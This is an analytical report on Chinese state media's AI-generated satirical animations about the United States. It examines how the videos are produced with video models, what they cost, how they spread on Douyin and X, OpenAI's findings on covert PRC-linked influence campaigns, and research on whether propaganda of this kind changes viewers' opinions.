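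A month later, Xinhua's *AIGC Video* (2026), whose label stands for "AI-generated content", marked the 250th anniversary of American independence with "250 Candles. A History Written in Smoke." The caption claimed that the United States had been at peace for less than two decades since 1776. The figure is that low only if small campaigns and interventions count as wars. Xinhua posted the video on Facebook, and at 8:05 that evening a user of the Chinese portal Sina shared it, commenting that this was how AI ought to be used.

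On 24 October, a month after Xi was the guest at a White House state dinner, Xinhua published another cartoon about American hypocrisy. *AI Cartoon* (2026) contrasted Washington's demands that other countries give up nuclear weapons with Global Thunder 27, an American nuclear exercise that had begun that Thursday. The caption did not mention that China is expanding its own nuclear arsenal.

The dinner did not end the mockery, but it may have interrupted it, because there are no confirmed items between 4 July and 24 October. The sixteen-week gap could equally mean that outlets were ordered to be polite before and during the visit, or that cartoons came out as usual and attracted no attention outside China.

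The tone may also have changed. Trump himself appears in the tariff song and the penguin clip, while the captions from June, July and October name only the United States or Uncle Sam. Three captions are too few to establish a policy of sparing Trump, and the first two came out well before China's leader was due to visit him, though avoiding attacks on Trump would be a sensible compromise for a state outlet shortly before the visit.

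By November people in China were making fun of Trump's enthusiasm for AI, but most of the jokes came from private users. *When China laughs at the US' AI boom* (Tian, 2026) describes spoof AP reports and posters in the style of the Cultural Revolution, one of which blames an "AI bubble" on Trump and a "Gang of Four" of technology bosses. State media would find such jokes hard to copy because they compare Trump's Washington with the Communist Party's own language and past campaigns, and so make fun of both.

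### What recurs, and what changes with the audience

The most common theme in these videos is protection as a pretext. Dr. Mallory wants tariffs to protect American workers, and the eagle, the most familiar character, offers the doves a shield. In both cases, the protector causes the harm. The October cartoon makes the related accusation that Washington claims a right to nuclear deterrence while telling others to disarm.

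Ordinary Americans are the other regular victims. They go on strike in "A Fractured America", pay for tariffs in CGTN's song and bear the cost of the war in "Uncle Sam's family dinner". This lets the outlets attack the American government while appearing to side with its people.

Both ideas predate the AI videos. For *Understanding the Chinese Government's Growing Use of Anti-American Propaganda*, a Wilson Center study, Carothers read 1,776 People's Daily editorials about America from 2004 to 2023. Two of the three main narratives he found were that America is a dangerous hegemon that seeks to harm China and other countries, and that it has moral and social failings. The newspaper pushed all three harder from about 2018 or 2019, several years before CGTN's first AI series. Since the editorials were for Chinese readers, the videos seem to repeat to foreign audiences what the party was already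 telling people at home.

The style differs by audience. CCTV's film for Chinese viewers assumes knowledge of martial-arts films and classical sayings. The English-language videos use pop, rap, robots and internet memes, and they cite sources that Americans might trust, such as Yale and Moody's. They are also shorter. CGTN's and Xinhua's 2025 videos on tariffs each run about three minutes, while the clip about the doves lasts 18 seconds.

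The videos about Americans' living costs are plainly meant for Americans. It is less obvious who the Latin American clip is for. Its subject would interest viewers in Mexico or Peru, but the eagle speaks English and the Chinese embassy in Washington posted it. It may have been meant as much for American journalists, who did report on it.

### Is there a trend?

No complete count of these videos is known. The AP wrote of "several" in recent months. The table has one entry for 2024, two for 2025 and seven for 2026, but this is weak evidence of rapid growth. Foreign reporters tend to write about such videos when they concern a dispute already in the news, so a year with news about Greenland, a Latin American summit and a war will produce more known cases. Xinhua's regular "AI Cartoon" label also suggests that nobody outside China has written about many of these items.

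State outlets have repeatedly made AI content against the United States since 2024, and Xinhua was still doing so in October 2026. It is unknown how fast this output has grown or what share it makes up of everything they publish. On Xinhua's page, the June cartoon appeared next to items about giant pandas, the wheat harvest and sunset at the Great Wall.

Some American commentary has gone well beyond this evidence. An opinion article on Fox News in April 2026 took the embassy's dove video as a sign that Beijing "no longer feels the need to hide its contempt". But the embassy's post had lasted less than two days, which weakens that claim.

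A rise in anti-American videos could also be part of a wider rise in AI content, because Chinese state outlets target other countries too. In June 2026 Xinhua published "Delusions of Conspirators", an AI cartoon about Japan and the Philippines, which were holding talks on a maritime boundary in waters east of Taiwan. Shanghai Sun's *AI Cartoon* reproduces the cartoon with Xinhua's caption that the conspirators' plans are "doomed to fail".

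Before Taiwan's election in January 2024, more than 100 deepfake videos showed fake newsreaders attacking the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen. Al Jazeera cites a Taipei Times report that attributed the videos to China's Ministry of State Security, based on national security sources. Xinhua signs its cartoons and labels them as AI, but these videos hid their origin and imitated real news.

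## How are the videos made, and what did AI change?

A short AI animation consists of dozens of clips, each a few seconds long, which people edit together. The clips come from a video model, an AI system that produces video from text, images or other clips. The model replaces most of the drawing and filming, but people still decide on the story and reject a lot of the model's output.

Chinese state outlets say little about how they make their political videos. Commercial studios and independent creators in China are much more open, and they probably use similar methods.

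### From script to finished film

One of the best-documented cases is a four-minute film about Huo Qubing, an ancient Chinese general, which a small studio in Wuhan released in February 2026. Xinhua's *AI-powered Chinese hero tale captivates global audience* (2026) reports that the director, Yang Hanhan, finished the script before her team generated about 1,700 still images, chose 90 of them as a storyboard, and used those to produce roughly 500 video clips. The team then edited the clips and added music and sound effects. One person wrote and directed, another ran the AI tools and edited, and a third handled the sound.

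Many teams also prepare reference images of the characters and places. The team behind "Beyond Wukong", an AI-generated drama on Hunan's state television, built 340 character designs and 285 scene designs that it could reuse in later episodes, according to *How AI is rewriting China's TV playbook* (Zhang and Bai, 2026). The makers of a 68-minute AI film began preparing such material while the writers were still discussing the script, according to their interview with DoNews, *首部AIGC故事片《奇谭》，究竟是怎么做出来的？*.

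Next, an operator writes a prompt for each shot and usually attaches the storyboard picture. The prompts can be very detailed. Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One* describes a prompt from Qidian Interactive, a studio in Wuxi, for a fight in a watch repair shop. It specified the camera, the lens and the light sources, and divided the scene into timed shots, including a three-second shot of a man roaring and lunging for a watch.

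The first result is often unusable, so the operator tries again. Chinese studios call this "drawing cards", and some employ people mainly to do it. Huang, who works at a Shanghai production company, told Sixth Tone that she usually needs three to five attempts per shot. Maoziqi, who makes popular videos about two AI-generated cats, used to need about ten for each segment and now often needs more, according to Xinhua's *Viral AI-generated pets win hearts, revenue for Chinese creators* (2026). His standards have probably risen as the models have improved.

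Voices can come from actors, a speech generator or the video model itself. Finally, an editor cuts the clips to length, balances the sound, and adds subtitles and the AI label that Chinese rules require.

### Why characters kept changing

Most video models use a method called diffusion. During training, engineers add random noise to a huge number of captioned clips, and the model learns to remove it. To make a new clip, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the prompt. It works on all the frames together, so an eagle usually looks the same at the end of the clip as it did at the start.

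The next clip starts from fresh noise. A prompt such as "a white eagle wearing a crown" fits many different eagles, and a basic model keeps no record of the one it made before, so the beak, crown or robe may change from shot to shot. Panda Shorts' *Tech Chooses for Us, But We Crave Aliveness* (2026) also attributes this to the randomness of diffusion and the lack of memory between frames, and quotes viewers who complained that a character's face kept changing. Huang has seen a single-seat sofa reappear with two seats, and leather turn into fabric.

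Operators keep a character's appearance consistent mainly by using reference images. Attaching the same picture of the eagle every time gives the model something much more specific than words to match. Scenes with several characters remain harder. *Seedance 2.0* (2026), the Chinese company ByteDance's technical report on its video model, lists consistency across multiple subjects among the remaining weaknesses, along with lip-sync errors when several characters speak.

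Sound used to be made separately from the pictures. *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025), ByteDance's report on an earlier version, describes a model trained on both that generates them together, which makes it easier to match a voice to a moving mouth or the sound of clashing swords to the picture. The company then improved it with a reward model, a second system that scores the results for qualities such as motion and sound.

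### From an in-house model to Seedance

China Media Group, CCTV's parent, was experimenting with AI animation tools two years before the Golden Flow Valley film. On 23 February 2024, it launched *Qianqiu Shisong*, an AI-generated animated series about classical Chinese poems, and opened an AI studio at the same ceremony. A partner from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory said the project had started six months earlier, according to CCTV+'s *CMG launches first AI-generated animated series* (2024).

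The series has 26 episodes of seven minutes each. Cartoon Brew, an animation news site, reports that the broadcaster and the laboratory made it with their own model, CMG Media GPT, which they had trained on traditional poetry and the broadcaster's archive. The laboratory said they used AI at every stage of production, but people still did much of the work. Ma and Li (2024) explain in a Chinese television journal that the team filmed real people to capture their movements and expressions, then used the data to animate the poets.

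The broadcaster's head, Shen Haixiong, who is also a deputy head of the party's propaganda department, wrote in a WeChat post about the launch that embracing AI would help build "a new type of international mainstream media". CGTN's AI series about American decline appeared the following month, but there is no evidence that it used the same model.

ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in China in early February 2026. The model makes 4- to 15-second clips with sound, and accepts up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips as references. In ByteDance's own tests, raters scored clips from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as usable. For motion in clips made from text alone, 98% of Seedance 2.0's results were usable, up from 47% for version 1.5, and the share scoring at least 4 rose from 1% to 67%.

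ByteDance designed that test, so the size of the jump may be overstated. But in early April the model also led the video rankings on Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous clips. HappyHorse-1.0, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, then rose to first place in several categories on independent leaderboards, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Chinese broadcasters therefore had more than one strong domestic model to choose from by the spring.

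ByteDance said fight scenes were one of Seedance 2.0's strengths. TechNode reported that Yuen Woo-ping, a veteran director of martial-arts films, used the model for the end credits of *Blades of the Guardians*. A wuxia fable was therefore both a practical and a cultural choice for an AI film in early 2026.

Seedance 2.5 followed on 31 July. It doubled the maximum clip length to 30 seconds and raised the limit on reference images to 30, according to ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). Users can also extend a clip several times and edit particular moments without starting again. Within a month, a creator had used it with two image tools to make a 26-minute film about a historian of monsters. Jiang's *AI-generated Chinese short film goes viral* (2026) mentions the film's consistent character designs, which suggests that the old problem of keeping characters consistent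 has become manageable even in films several times longer than CCTV's.

### What has CCTV disclosed about its film?

No known public statement by CCTV gives details of the tools, team, schedule or budget for the Golden Flow Valley film, and Chen and Zheng's news reports on it do not either. CCTV may have used Seedance 2.0, another company's model, its own model or a mixture.

Anyone in China could use Seedance 2.0 through ByteDance's consumer apps. On 4 March, two weeks before the film came out, only invited business clients could connect their own software to the model, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance announces API pricing for AI video model Seedance 2.0* (2026). A state broadcaster might well have been among those clients, but no list is public.

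The film's plot depends on the killing of Iran's leader, so the team had at most the eighteen days between that event and the release to make it. Yang's team made one of similar length in four days.

CCTV's silence does not reflect a general reluctance to talk about AI. In October, China Media Group's Korean-language site published an item on how the group recreated historical footage with a large AI model for a gala about the Long March, the Communist army's retreat across China in the 1930s. A patriotic gala is easier to discuss abroad than a film mocking another government, though CCTV has not given this as a reason for its silence.

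### What would a five-minute film cost?

A hypothetical five-minute film made of 5- to 10-second shots would need 30 to 60 of them. At ten attempts per shot, the team would generate 300 to 600 clips. ByteDance charges by length, so the team would pay for 3,000 seconds of video whichever shot length it used. This example does not estimate CCTV's actual spending.

ByteDance charges by the token, a small unit of data. A 15-second clip from Seedance 2.0 uses about 308,880 tokens, and a million tokens cost 46 yuan if the user supplies no video, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 video model costs about $0.14 per second* (2026). At that price, 3,000 seconds would cost about 2,800 yuan, or a little over $400. Seedance 2.5 costs 70 yuan per million tokens, as Phoenix's *消息称Seedance 2.5将于今日下午两点开放API公测* (2026) reported in August. If it uses tokens at the same rate, 3,000 seconds would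 cost about 4,300 yuan ($640), or about 1,300 yuan with only three attempts per shot.

Yang's film fits this range, since she put its computing cost at 3,000 yuan. Xinmin Weekly (2026), a Shanghai magazine, explained that this covered only the charges for turning storyboard images into video. It did not include wages, and a team of nearly 20 supported the three people who made the film. After the figure spread in the Chinese press, clients mistook it for the full cost and asked the head of a Shanghai studio why he charged several hundred thousand yuan for something that others could make for 3,000.

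The magazine's figures for AI-made comic dramas, the closest commercial product, are a better guide to the full cost of making a film. One producer put the average at 1,000 to 1,200 yuan per minute, while a director said the top grade could cost several thousand. At those rates, a five-minute film would cost about 5,000 to 6,000 yuan at average quality and perhaps 15,000 to 40,000 at the top. Computing makes up a smaller share of the cost in higher-quality films.

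Conventional production costs much more. The table gives three comparisons that producers offered to Xinmin Weekly, Sixth Tone, and Zhang and Bai.

| Project | Conventional production | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30-second film for a new car | Several hundred thousand yuan | Tens of thousands of yuan; three nights' work |
| Qidian's fantasy about clay figurines | 8–10 million yuan; three years | About 1 million yuan; two months |
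| "Beyond Wukong" | The cost of a top-tier live-action drama | One-eighth to one-tenth of that cost |

All three comparisons suggest savings of around 90%, but they come from companies with AI productions to promote, and the conventional figures are budgets or customary prices for work that was never done. At the car film's conventional rate, five minutes would cost several million yuan. That rate is extreme because advertisers pay for very fine 3D modelling, and a simple hand-drawn cartoon would cost far less.

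CCTV is so large that money was probably never the main obstacle to making a five-minute cartoon. Low costs matter more for smaller items, such as Xinhua's 18-second clip of caged doves. Few editors would have commissioned such clips if each had needed an animation studio.

### A large pool of trained people

State outlets can draw on a big commercial AI video industry. China released nearly 550,000 micro-dramas, short series that people mostly watch on their phones, between January and October 2026. The head of the national broadcasting regulator said AI productions made up more than 94% of them, Xinhua reported. The research firm DataEye estimated that over 500,000 people worked on AI-made series and animated dramas in the first half of the year.

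Many AI video makers learned quickly. Yang had no film background at the start of 2025, when she and three colleagues took more than a week to make a one-minute advertisement for Wuhan noodles. Others already had relevant skills. Qidian employs former animators, cinematographers and lighting artists, who use their experience to create prompts and presets for less experienced staff. By June 2026, two months after its Wuxi base opened, the studio was making four or five dramas a day.

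Commercial AI studios already do some work for the state. When Sixth Tone visited, one Qidian team was making a Dragon Boat Festival video for a local government. Some cities also subsidise computing power for AI studios. This doesn't prove that a commercial studio worked on the anti-American videos, but people who could make them are no longer rare.

### Didn't states make good cartoons before AI?

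People were using animal cartoons to tell political stories before AI video models existed. The CIA secretly financed the 1954 British cartoon of George Orwell's *Animal Farm*, and *Year Hare Affair* depicted the United States as an eagle long before CCTV did.

But both took a lot of drawing. *Generative AI for Cel-Animation*, a survey of the field, lists the traditional steps, which include planning the layout, drawing the key poses, filling in the movement between them and colouring the result. At 12 drawings per second, a common rate in hand-drawn animation, a five-minute film needs 3,600 drawings. The schedule of *Animal Farm*, which began production in 1951, suits a fable about Stalinism, but a film about a war that might end within weeks could be out of date before it is finished.

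The strongest case for AI's importance is therefore speed, but only in comparison with other animation. A newspaper cartoonist can respond to the news in an afternoon, and in 2018 a CGTN presenter mocked Trump's tariffs with little more than a letter and a camera. AI allowed state media to respond within days with several minutes of fairly polished animation. The tariff videos of April 2025 took only a day, although Trump had promised the tariffs for weeks and the teams could have prepared.

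AI animation still has visible flaws. Chen Jie, a project director at Qidian, said that AI characters can still look "oily" and that fine details look wrong when he freezes a frame. Light Chaser Animation, a leading Chinese studio, kept AI-generated images out of its 2026 feature about the Three Kingdoms because the tools did not meet its standards for consistency, which are much higher than those a short satire on a phone screen has to meet.

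AI has changed the writing less. Maoziqi writes every script himself because he finds AI plots formulaic and lacking in tension. The joke about the golden needles and the wooden birds depends on knowing which facts about the war would embarrass Washington, and a better video model would not have provided that knowledge.

Officials also still decide what a party-run broadcaster may say about a war, although Qidian's software can warn that a scene may run into trouble with content reviewers. Beijing had already made up its mind on Iran, but on a subject where it had not, political approval could easily take longer than production.

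Cheap production does not bring an audience either. *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, which its promoters billed as China's first AI-generated cinema feature, took only 1.79 million yuan (about $266,000) in its first two and a half weeks. Promotion is often the largest expense in the comic-drama business, and the head of the Shanghai studio told Xinmin Weekly that 10 million yuan in revenue might leave only one or two million in profit. CCTV can promote a film on its own channels and accounts, an advantage it had long before it used AI.

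## Who watched the videos, and how did they spread?

The Golden Flow Valley film was a hit in China soon after its release, and a copy with English subtitles then drew a fairly large audience on X. The total number of viewers is unknown. The published figures are social media likes and views, each covering only a few hours or days.

### From CCTV's accounts to X

CCTV first posted the film on Wednesday 18 March 2026. Zheng reported that it won nearly a million likes within hours and filled comment boards, but did not name the platform. It is also unclear when this happened, because Zheng, writing on 31 March, said the film went viral "last week", although CCTV had released it almost two weeks earlier. Either the film took a few days to become popular or Zheng's dating is imprecise.

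According to Chen, social media users praised the film's themes, details and use of AI for a political message. The AP also found rave reviews from Chinese viewers, who liked that the film made a complicated war easy to follow.

Users then made what Chen calls a wave of sequels. Chen does not count them, and it is unclear which part of the story they took up. Making a sequel takes more effort than liking a video, so the sequels are better evidence than the likes that people enjoyed the eagle and the cats. But some creators may have just wanted traffic. Xinhua's article on AI pets reported that AI animal stories already earn money for Chinese creators.

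Outside China, a copy was on YouTube by 21 March. The film became popular with English speakers after an X user added subtitles and posted it, and that copy drew more than 1 million views in a few days, according to the AP report in Newsday. No known report, including the AP's, identifies the user. It could have been a fan, a critic of the war or someone working for Beijing, so the subtitled copy is weak evidence of spontaneous foreign demand.

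Some Americans shared the film because they agreed with it. Blog for Arizona's *The Whole World is Laughing At US* called the war a "military folly" and said the film was drawing laughs worldwide, but gave no evidence of how far it had spread. The blog's writer plainly opposed the war already and used the film to mock it.

The reported audience also grew when Fakti, a Bulgarian news site, published an account very close to Zheng's but with "millions of likes and comments" in place of "nearly a million likes".

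The table sets the two main figures for the film beside those for other Chinese videos.

| Video | Audience figure | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Flow Valley film in China | Nearly 1 million likes | "Within hours" | Zheng |
| Subtitled copy on X | Over 1 million views | A few days | Newsday |
| Chinese military's video on US deployments in the Gulf, Douyin | Over 6 million likes | By 31 March 2026 | Zheng |
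| Maoziqi's clip of two AI cats fishing, Bilibili | About 6.3 million views | Five weeks | Xinhua |
| AI film about a historian of monsters, Bilibili | Over 14.5 million views | By 25 August 2026 | Jiang |

Maoziqi's account gives a rough idea of how likes relate to views. His 92 clips on Bilibili, a Chinese video site, have about 92 million views and 6.5 million likes, or one like for every 14 views. At that rate, a million likes would mean about 14 million views. The true number could be very different, because cat videos and war fables get likes at different rates.

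CCTV's film was therefore popular, but other Chinese videos did as well or better. Alicja Bachulska, the China analyst whom Zheng interviewed, thought AI made official narratives "much more palatable" and "fun" for audiences at home. She may be right, but the military's post, which used satellite images and an analysis of American deployments, got six times as many likes. Many Chinese users were evidently interested in the war even without animation.

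### What do likes and views measure?

A view can indicate less than a like, which at least requires someone to tap a button. X adds to a post's view count when the post appears on a screen, so the million views of the subtitled copy may include people who scrolled past it and people who saw it twice. The count also does not show where the viewers were or how many watched all five minutes. Finding out whether the film changed anyone's opinion would require surveys or experiments.

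Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, plays a recommended video as soon as a user opens the app, according to Lu and Pan's *The Pervasive Presence of Chinese Government Content on Douyin Trending Videos* (2022). It fills the feed even if the user hasn't followed any accounts. Tapping a trending topic starts another video, and once the user has seen everything on that topic, the app moves on to the next topic.

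Disagreement is harder to see in China than approval. Before the 2020 American election, the reporters Zhang and Hu found almost no political content from ordinary users on Douyin, while government agencies uploaded thousands of videos (*Behind the Great Firewall, the Chinese version of TikTok is worlds apart*). A viewer who thought CCTV's film was unfair to the United States had good reason to keep quiet. The comments are therefore not a fair sample of what viewers thought, although there is no evidence that censors removed criticism of this film, and much of the praise was probably sincere.

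Fake accounts can also inflate the numbers. *Dynamics of Trends and Attention in Chinese Social Media*, a 2013 study, followed the top trending keywords on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, for 30 days and found that fraudulent accounts heavily manipulated many of them. Once the researchers removed those accounts' posts, the remaining trends lasted and faded much as trends did on Twitter. The study is too old to show how Weibo works now, and no one has shown that bots boosted CCTV's film.

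### How official videos get seen on Douyin

State accounts had a strong position on Douyin well before the AI animations. Lu and Pan recorded the app's list of trending topics every hour between 18 March and 17 June 2020. They later collected the 50,813 videos attached to those topics and sorted them by who had posted them. Accounts belonging to the party, the government or state media posted 42.5% of the videos, ordinary users 30.8%, celebrities 14.7% and non-state media 12.0%. These figures leave out videos about Covid-19, because including them would have made an unusual period look normal.

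Topics trended on Douyin for reasons besides popularity. The app may list a topic because the authorities ask it to, or in partnership with them. In 2018, for example, it worked with the Ministry of Public Security to promote a topic saluting the police and army. Such a topic can collect millions of views partly because the app promotes it.

Only 33.7% of the state accounts' trending videos were propaganda, even though Lu and Pan defined the word very broadly. They counted anything about the Chinese authorities, including notices of road closures, and anything that denigrated foreign countries, so CCTV's fable would certainly have qualified. Another 30% of the trending videos were human-interest stories, about things like a supermoon or a boy who fell from a building.

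One possible explanation is that users preferred the lighter videos, so the propaganda failed to trend. To check, Lu and Pan looked separately at topics that only state accounts had posted about, where official choices should matter more than public taste. Propaganda made up a larger share of these videos, but still less than half for every type of state account. The accounts apparently chose to post a lot of ordinary content. Lu and Pan suggest that this could build a bigger audience for the propaganda, though it could also make the accounts seem less authoritative.

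State accounts also made their videos bright and very short, two features that earlier research had linked to more attention. CCTV's film, however, ran for five minutes and relied on a plot to keep people watching.

CCTV's film did very well even though it came from a central state broadcaster and was openly ideological. A later study by Lu, Pan and two colleagues makes that look even more unusual. According to *Propaganda from the Bottom Up*, the Stanford research centre SCCEI's summary of the study, local government accounts on Douyin got more likes, shares and comments than central ones. Their videos were mostly about everyday good deeds, with less ideology and nationalism. When central and local accounts posted matching videos, the local account had posted first in 55% of cases.

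Officials also word posts to attract attention. What's on Weibo's *The Hashtagification of Chinese Propaganda* describes how they put political messages into hashtags that users can easily repeat. In *Capturing Clicks*, Lu and Pan examined the titles of 197,303 propaganda posts by 213 city governments on WeChat and found clickbait across the country.

All of this gives CCTV advantages that an independent animator lacks, but it is not direct evidence that Douyin promoted the Golden Flow Valley film. Lu and Pan's figures on trending videos are also six years old.

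### The "matrix" abroad

The AP reported that the Chinese Communist Party has built a massive "matrix" of accounts on foreign platforms, run by diplomats, state media, influencers "and even bots". The AP did not say how many accounts there are or estimate how many people they reach. In June 2020, the Chinese government reported a partial count of 25,313 official accounts on Douyin, but there is no comparable public total for X or Facebook.

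Diplomats and state outlets are the easiest to observe because they post under their own names. The Chinese embassy in Washington, for instance, posted Xinhua's caged-doves clip on X. Videos posted abroad can also return to China. A Sina user shared Xinhua's anniversary video from Facebook and filed it under "overseas novelties" for readers at home. A video in English can therefore also show Chinese people that their state media are standing up to Washington.

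Influencers are harder to classify. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026) collected about 40,000 TikTok videos from some 23,000 accounts, starting with a search for "#China" in February 2025 and then following links between accounts. The researchers checked by hand the accounts that mentioned China often, and counted one as a pro-China foreign influencer if at least three of its ten latest videos were about China, it portrayed the country positively, and it was not a known state outlet.

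The researchers identified influencers who had posted 3,321 videos, compared with 316 from official state media accounts. Most of the favourable TikTok videos in this collection therefore came from people with no official label. But the criteria for identifying influencers do not test whether Beijing paid or instructed anyone, so a tourist who often posts about Chinese food could qualify. The figures also show how many videos were posted, not how many people saw them, and a single popular video can reach more people than hundreds of others.

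Chinese state media have accused Americans of paying influencers too. China Daily's *一条视频5000美金，AI巨头雇人骂中国？* (2026) cited a report in the American magazine Wired that the group Build American AI was offering influencers $5,000 a video to warn about Chinese AI. China Daily has an obvious interest in the story. Its complaint that viewers cannot tell who is paying applies equally to undisclosed Chinese sponsorship.

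### What did OpenAI find?

CCTV and Xinhua broadcast openly, so viewers can see who made a video and discount it accordingly. A covert influence operation hides its source, usually behind fake accounts. If someone pretending to be a worried American posted Xinhua's eagle animation, viewers would see the same pictures without knowing their source, the most useful fact about them.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two covert campaigns. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had banned two groups of users who probably worked from China. Both groups wrote their requests in Chinese and used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to get around OpenAI's block on China.

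The group that OpenAI named "Tech and Tariffs" asked for short comments and political cartoons criticising American trade and technology policy. It wanted the cartoons to show Trump but not China or Xi. South China Morning Post's *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs, data centres* (2026) describes one in which Trump swings a hammer at a wall labelled "Global Future" and another in which he saws apart the ladder he is standing on. Accounts that OpenAI considered probably fake then posted them on X. The group also asked for material in Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan.

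The second group, "Data Center Bandwagon", posed as Americans and blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. It asked ChatGPT for comic strips about prices in a power grid's capacity auctions and posted them with links to real news stories. It also tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad, but ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on one of them, Li Ying.

The evidence tying the groups to the Chinese state differs in strength:

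- **Data Center Bandwagon.** OpenAI thought the users were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial-level government clients. They had uploaded a work report on how to build believable Facebook accounts, keep spares and avoid detection.
- **Tech and Tariffs.** The users' vocabulary suggested people in the public security system, which includes the police. One called the accounts a "water army", Chinese slang for a mass of coordinated commenters, and asked for content that would benefit China. OpenAI could not establish which institution they belonged to.

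Neither campaign seems to have reached many real people. OpenAI put "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One, the lowest level of a scale that measures how far influence operations spread, because it stayed on one platform and did not spread to a wider audience. Most of the posts received little or no visible engagement. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the research, but that China opposed "groundless attacks or smears" and wanted AI to be a force for good.

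OpenAI had an unusually good view of these operations because it could read the operators' requests as well as their posts. But it sees only what people do with its own models, and its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), had already described a Chinese influence operator who used more than one company's AI. OpenAI would not see operators who run Chinese models on their own computers, so the two failures it found may not be typical.

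OpenAI also had a stake in the subject, because it depends on data centres and accounts linked to "Tech and Tariffs" had spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, expected the findings to encourage Republicans and AI supporters who blamed foreign meddling for the dispute over data centres. OpenAI's evidence does little to support that charge, since the company found no sign that the campaign had shifted opinion. A few ignored posts on X are also a poor explanation for the November votes, in which opponents of data centres won 44 of the 45 local ballot measures that had been fully counted, according to figures from the consulting firm Redbud that Tian cites.

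OpenAI reported no link between these accounts and the animations from CCTV or Xinhua. Both the cartoons and the animations mock Washington and leave China out, but that choice is too obvious to prove coordination. Judging by the available figures, the open approach worked better. CCTV's film, which did not hide its origin, drew over a million views on X, while the disguised cartoons went almost unnoticed there.

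### Jokes that also apply to China

Ordinary users also mock the United States, and their jokes do not always benefit the Chinese state. A few days after the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, a supposed AP report circulated on WeChat. It urged American officials to "thoroughly study and grasp the important spirit" of the Democratic Party's policy on technology monopolies. Tian explains that the Chinese Communist Party writes about its own documents this way.

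The spoof also included the slogan "Data centres are for computing, not speculation," adapted from Xi's well-known line that houses are for living in. Its promised "three red lines" to limit borrowing by AI companies took their name from a policy that Beijing had used on indebted property developers. Readers could take both phrases as jokes about America's AI boom and reminders of China's housing bust.

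The mock Cultural Revolution poster about an "AI bubble" dates from October and became popular again after the election. Its "Gang of Four" is Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of Tesla. The original Gang of Four, Mao Zedong's wife and three allies, helped lead the Cultural Revolution.

In the sharpest example, a long post on X on 6 November, the commentator Cui Mao compared Trump's AI drive to the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's 1958 campaign, whose impossible production targets contributed to a devastating famine. A slogan from that time promised that the bolder the people were, the more the land would produce. Cui replaced the harvest with the output of GPUs, the chips that run AI. He also imagined "backyard model training", a reference to the backyard furnaces in which villagers had tried to make steel.

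Cui posted this on a platform that Beijing blocks, where he could joke about the famine more freely than on WeChat. His comparison also fits present-day China. Tian points out that the country has built too many data centres of its own and leaves much of their computing capacity unused.

Tian gives no audience figures for any of the parodies. Even if there were figures, a Chinese reader might have liked a parody because they thought it made Trump look foolish, the party look foolish, or both.

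## Do such videos change minds?

No known experiment or survey has measured how the Golden Flow Valley film, or any other AI animation from a Chinese state outlet, affected viewers' opinions. Studies of similar material offer some guidance. In China, nationalist entertainment made viewers more hostile to foreigners for about a week. In the United States, ordinary clips from Chinese state media made viewers like China slightly less.

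### What do the experts' claims rest on?

Shi Anbin, the Tsinghua professor, predicted that AI "infotainment" would probably persuade young people worldwide. He also called it a new way to "engage global Gen Z audience", according to the AP report in Newsday, but that describes what the outlets hope to do.

Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank, said the message "clearly resonates", which "helps explain why such content gains traction online". But his only evidence that the message resonates was that the videos gain traction, so the argument is circular. People also share videos because they find them funny, strange or annoying.

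Andrew Chubb said the film was "hardly even like propaganda." Its story format could make it more persuasive, because people may be less on guard when they watch a story than when they hear a slogan. But Chubb was describing the film's genre, and did not say that it had persuaded anyone.

Alicja Bachulska made the narrowest claim, telling Zheng that AI makes official narratives "fun" for audiences in China compared with dry television coverage. More people may finish a film they enjoy, but many of them may already have agreed with its message.

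All four know the subject well, and their views are reasonable starting points. None of them reported a measured effect.

### Viewers in China

The best evidence on soft propaganda in China comes from Mattingly and Yao's *How Soft Propaganda Persuades* (2022). They showed more than 6,800 people in China real propaganda videos from television dramas, state-backed social media accounts and state newscasts. Each video had already drawn hundreds of thousands or millions of views, and most told stories of foreigners violating China's sovereignty.

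The videos made people angrier and more hostile to foreigners. The hostility was still higher than normal five to seven days later. Viewers were also more likely to sign a petition calling on Japan to apologise for its conduct in the Second World War. But the videos did not change their opinion of the Chinese government's performance, or their stated willingness to protest against it.

CCTV's film is also nationalist entertainment, and the bombing of the kittens' school seems designed to cause anger. It probably has at least some effect on Chinese viewers' feelings about the United States. But the victims in Mattingly and Yao's clips were Chinese, while CCTV's are Persian cats, and people may feel less anger on behalf of a distant country than on behalf of their own.

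The film could also do little to change the views of many Chinese viewers, who had been reading about American "hegemonism" in the war coverage for more than two weeks before it came out. *Framing Foreign Aid*, a study of Chinese opinion, shows how existing beliefs can limit a message's effect. About 79% of its respondents already believed that Chinese aid benefits both China and the recipient countries, and showing them different accounts of that aid did not change their support on average. CCTV's film may similarly have given people a more enjoyable version of what they already thought.

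Videos may not need to be entertaining to change minds. *The Effects of Television News Propaganda* (Pan, Shao and Xu, 2020) tested videos that closely resembled Chinese state news on people in China. Viewers moved towards the policies the videos supported, and the change was still there up to 48 hours later. The dry coverage Bachulska had in mind can therefore persuade people too, at least if they watch it.

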